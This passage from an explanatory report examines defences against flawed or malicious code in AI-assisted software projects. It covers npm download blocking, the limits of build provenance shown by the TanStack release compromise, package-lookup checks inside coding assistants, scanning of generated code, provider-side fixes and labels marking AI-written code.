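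The left-pad incident showed the harm that removing a package can do when others need it. Organisations can instead block downloads of a particular version. In October 2026, GitHub launched an npm firewall that can do this based on malware warnings, known vulnerabilities or a package's age, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026).

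### Valid proof of origin, malicious code

Build provenance is a signed record of which repository and automated process produced a package. It can expose an attacker who steals a maintainer's password and uploads a package from another computer, but it does not show that the code is sound.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, all with valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains how they did it:

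1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran it with the project's own permissions.
2. The code planted altered files in a store that the project's release process also used.
3. When the release process loaded those files, the attackers' code read a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory.
4. The attackers used the credential to publish the packages and sign their records.

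The records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. SLSA argues that stricter separation between builds would have prevented this attack, but acknowledges that even perfect separation can't show whether the source code is malicious.

Other attackers have done the same. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted release systems. Socket found valid provenance on all ten malicious versions of the code-generating package compromised in August.

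An honest mistake involves no such tricks. Version 1.4.3 of B could carry an accurate record, because B's maintainer did build it from B's repository.

Strict provenance rules can also block repairs. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if its proof of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the rule would have flagged at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious npm versions. It also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 14 of them because of a single release, semver 6.3.1. A maintainer had published that release by hand, and it was a genuine repair for a slow search pattern, the same kind of flaw as B's.

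### Checks inside the assistant

An assistant's software can check the packages the assistant chooses before they enter a project. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that looks up each package when the assistant tries to add it. If the package doesn't exist or the version is out of date, YUL blocks the change and returns an explanation, and the assistant tries again. With YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 first chose an outdated version in 42 runs and ended up with the latest release in 39 of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54.

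YUL's preference for the newest release conflicts with cooldowns and could have steered agents towards the malicious axios release. Recommending the newest release that is at least a day old would avoid most of this conflict. A registry lookup also can't detect an invented name once an attacker has registered it. It doesn't examine code the agent writes itself, so it would not have found the slow pattern in the travel agency's, school's and bank's programs.

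Scanning generated code could catch that pattern if the scanner is set up to detect it. The 57% reduction in Surikov's experiment came from repairs guided partly by the scanners' findings, and the same scanners were then used to measure the result. When the model had only a second model's review and general guidance, the reduction was 42%, which may be a better estimate of the real improvement. In both set-ups, nearly one repair in five introduced a new kind of finding. A 42% reduction would cut the 1,000 new cases a week in the earlier example to 580. Adding review by other AI companies' models may help less than expected, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

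Instructions to write secure code have varied widely in how well they work. Surikov cites one experiment in which a general security instruction cut vulnerabilities by up to 56%, and another in which detailed guidance for each type of weakness cut them by 94.5%. In the second experiment, the guidance covered weaknesses the researchers already knew the tasks would provoke. Such instructions were much less effective against the insecure file server and vulnerable package versions.

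### One correction at the provider

An AI company can change a model or its default instructions for all users at once, without anyone installing anything. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short took effect this quickly, though it made results worse. A successful correction could stop new cases just as quickly.

However, existing programs would still have the flaw. Agents working on those programs could also repeat it in new code, since they often copy insecure code from the project.

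The company could help clean up by having its assistant look for the old pattern whenever it opens a project. This would reach only projects where people still use the assistant, and a person would need to check each repair. A change that fixes one mistake can also introduce another for every user at the same time.

### Labels of AI authorship

A label could help people find other copies of a flaw, though it doesn't prevent the flaw. If the travel agency, the school and the bank all recorded which model wrote their date readers, anyone who found the flaw in one program and could see the others would know to check them. The label would need to name the model and its version, not just the tool.

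Labels are also easy to remove, as the *Vibe Security Radar* team found when it tried to trace the flaws in OpenClaw.

Labels add little when a flaw is easy to recognise from the code. Akhoundali and colleagues, for example, found insecure file servers by searching for the flawed pattern. Labels would be more useful when the same misunderstanding produces programs that look different, as in the contest problem about values on a grid. In either case the owners still have to fix the code, and few of the file servers' owners did.
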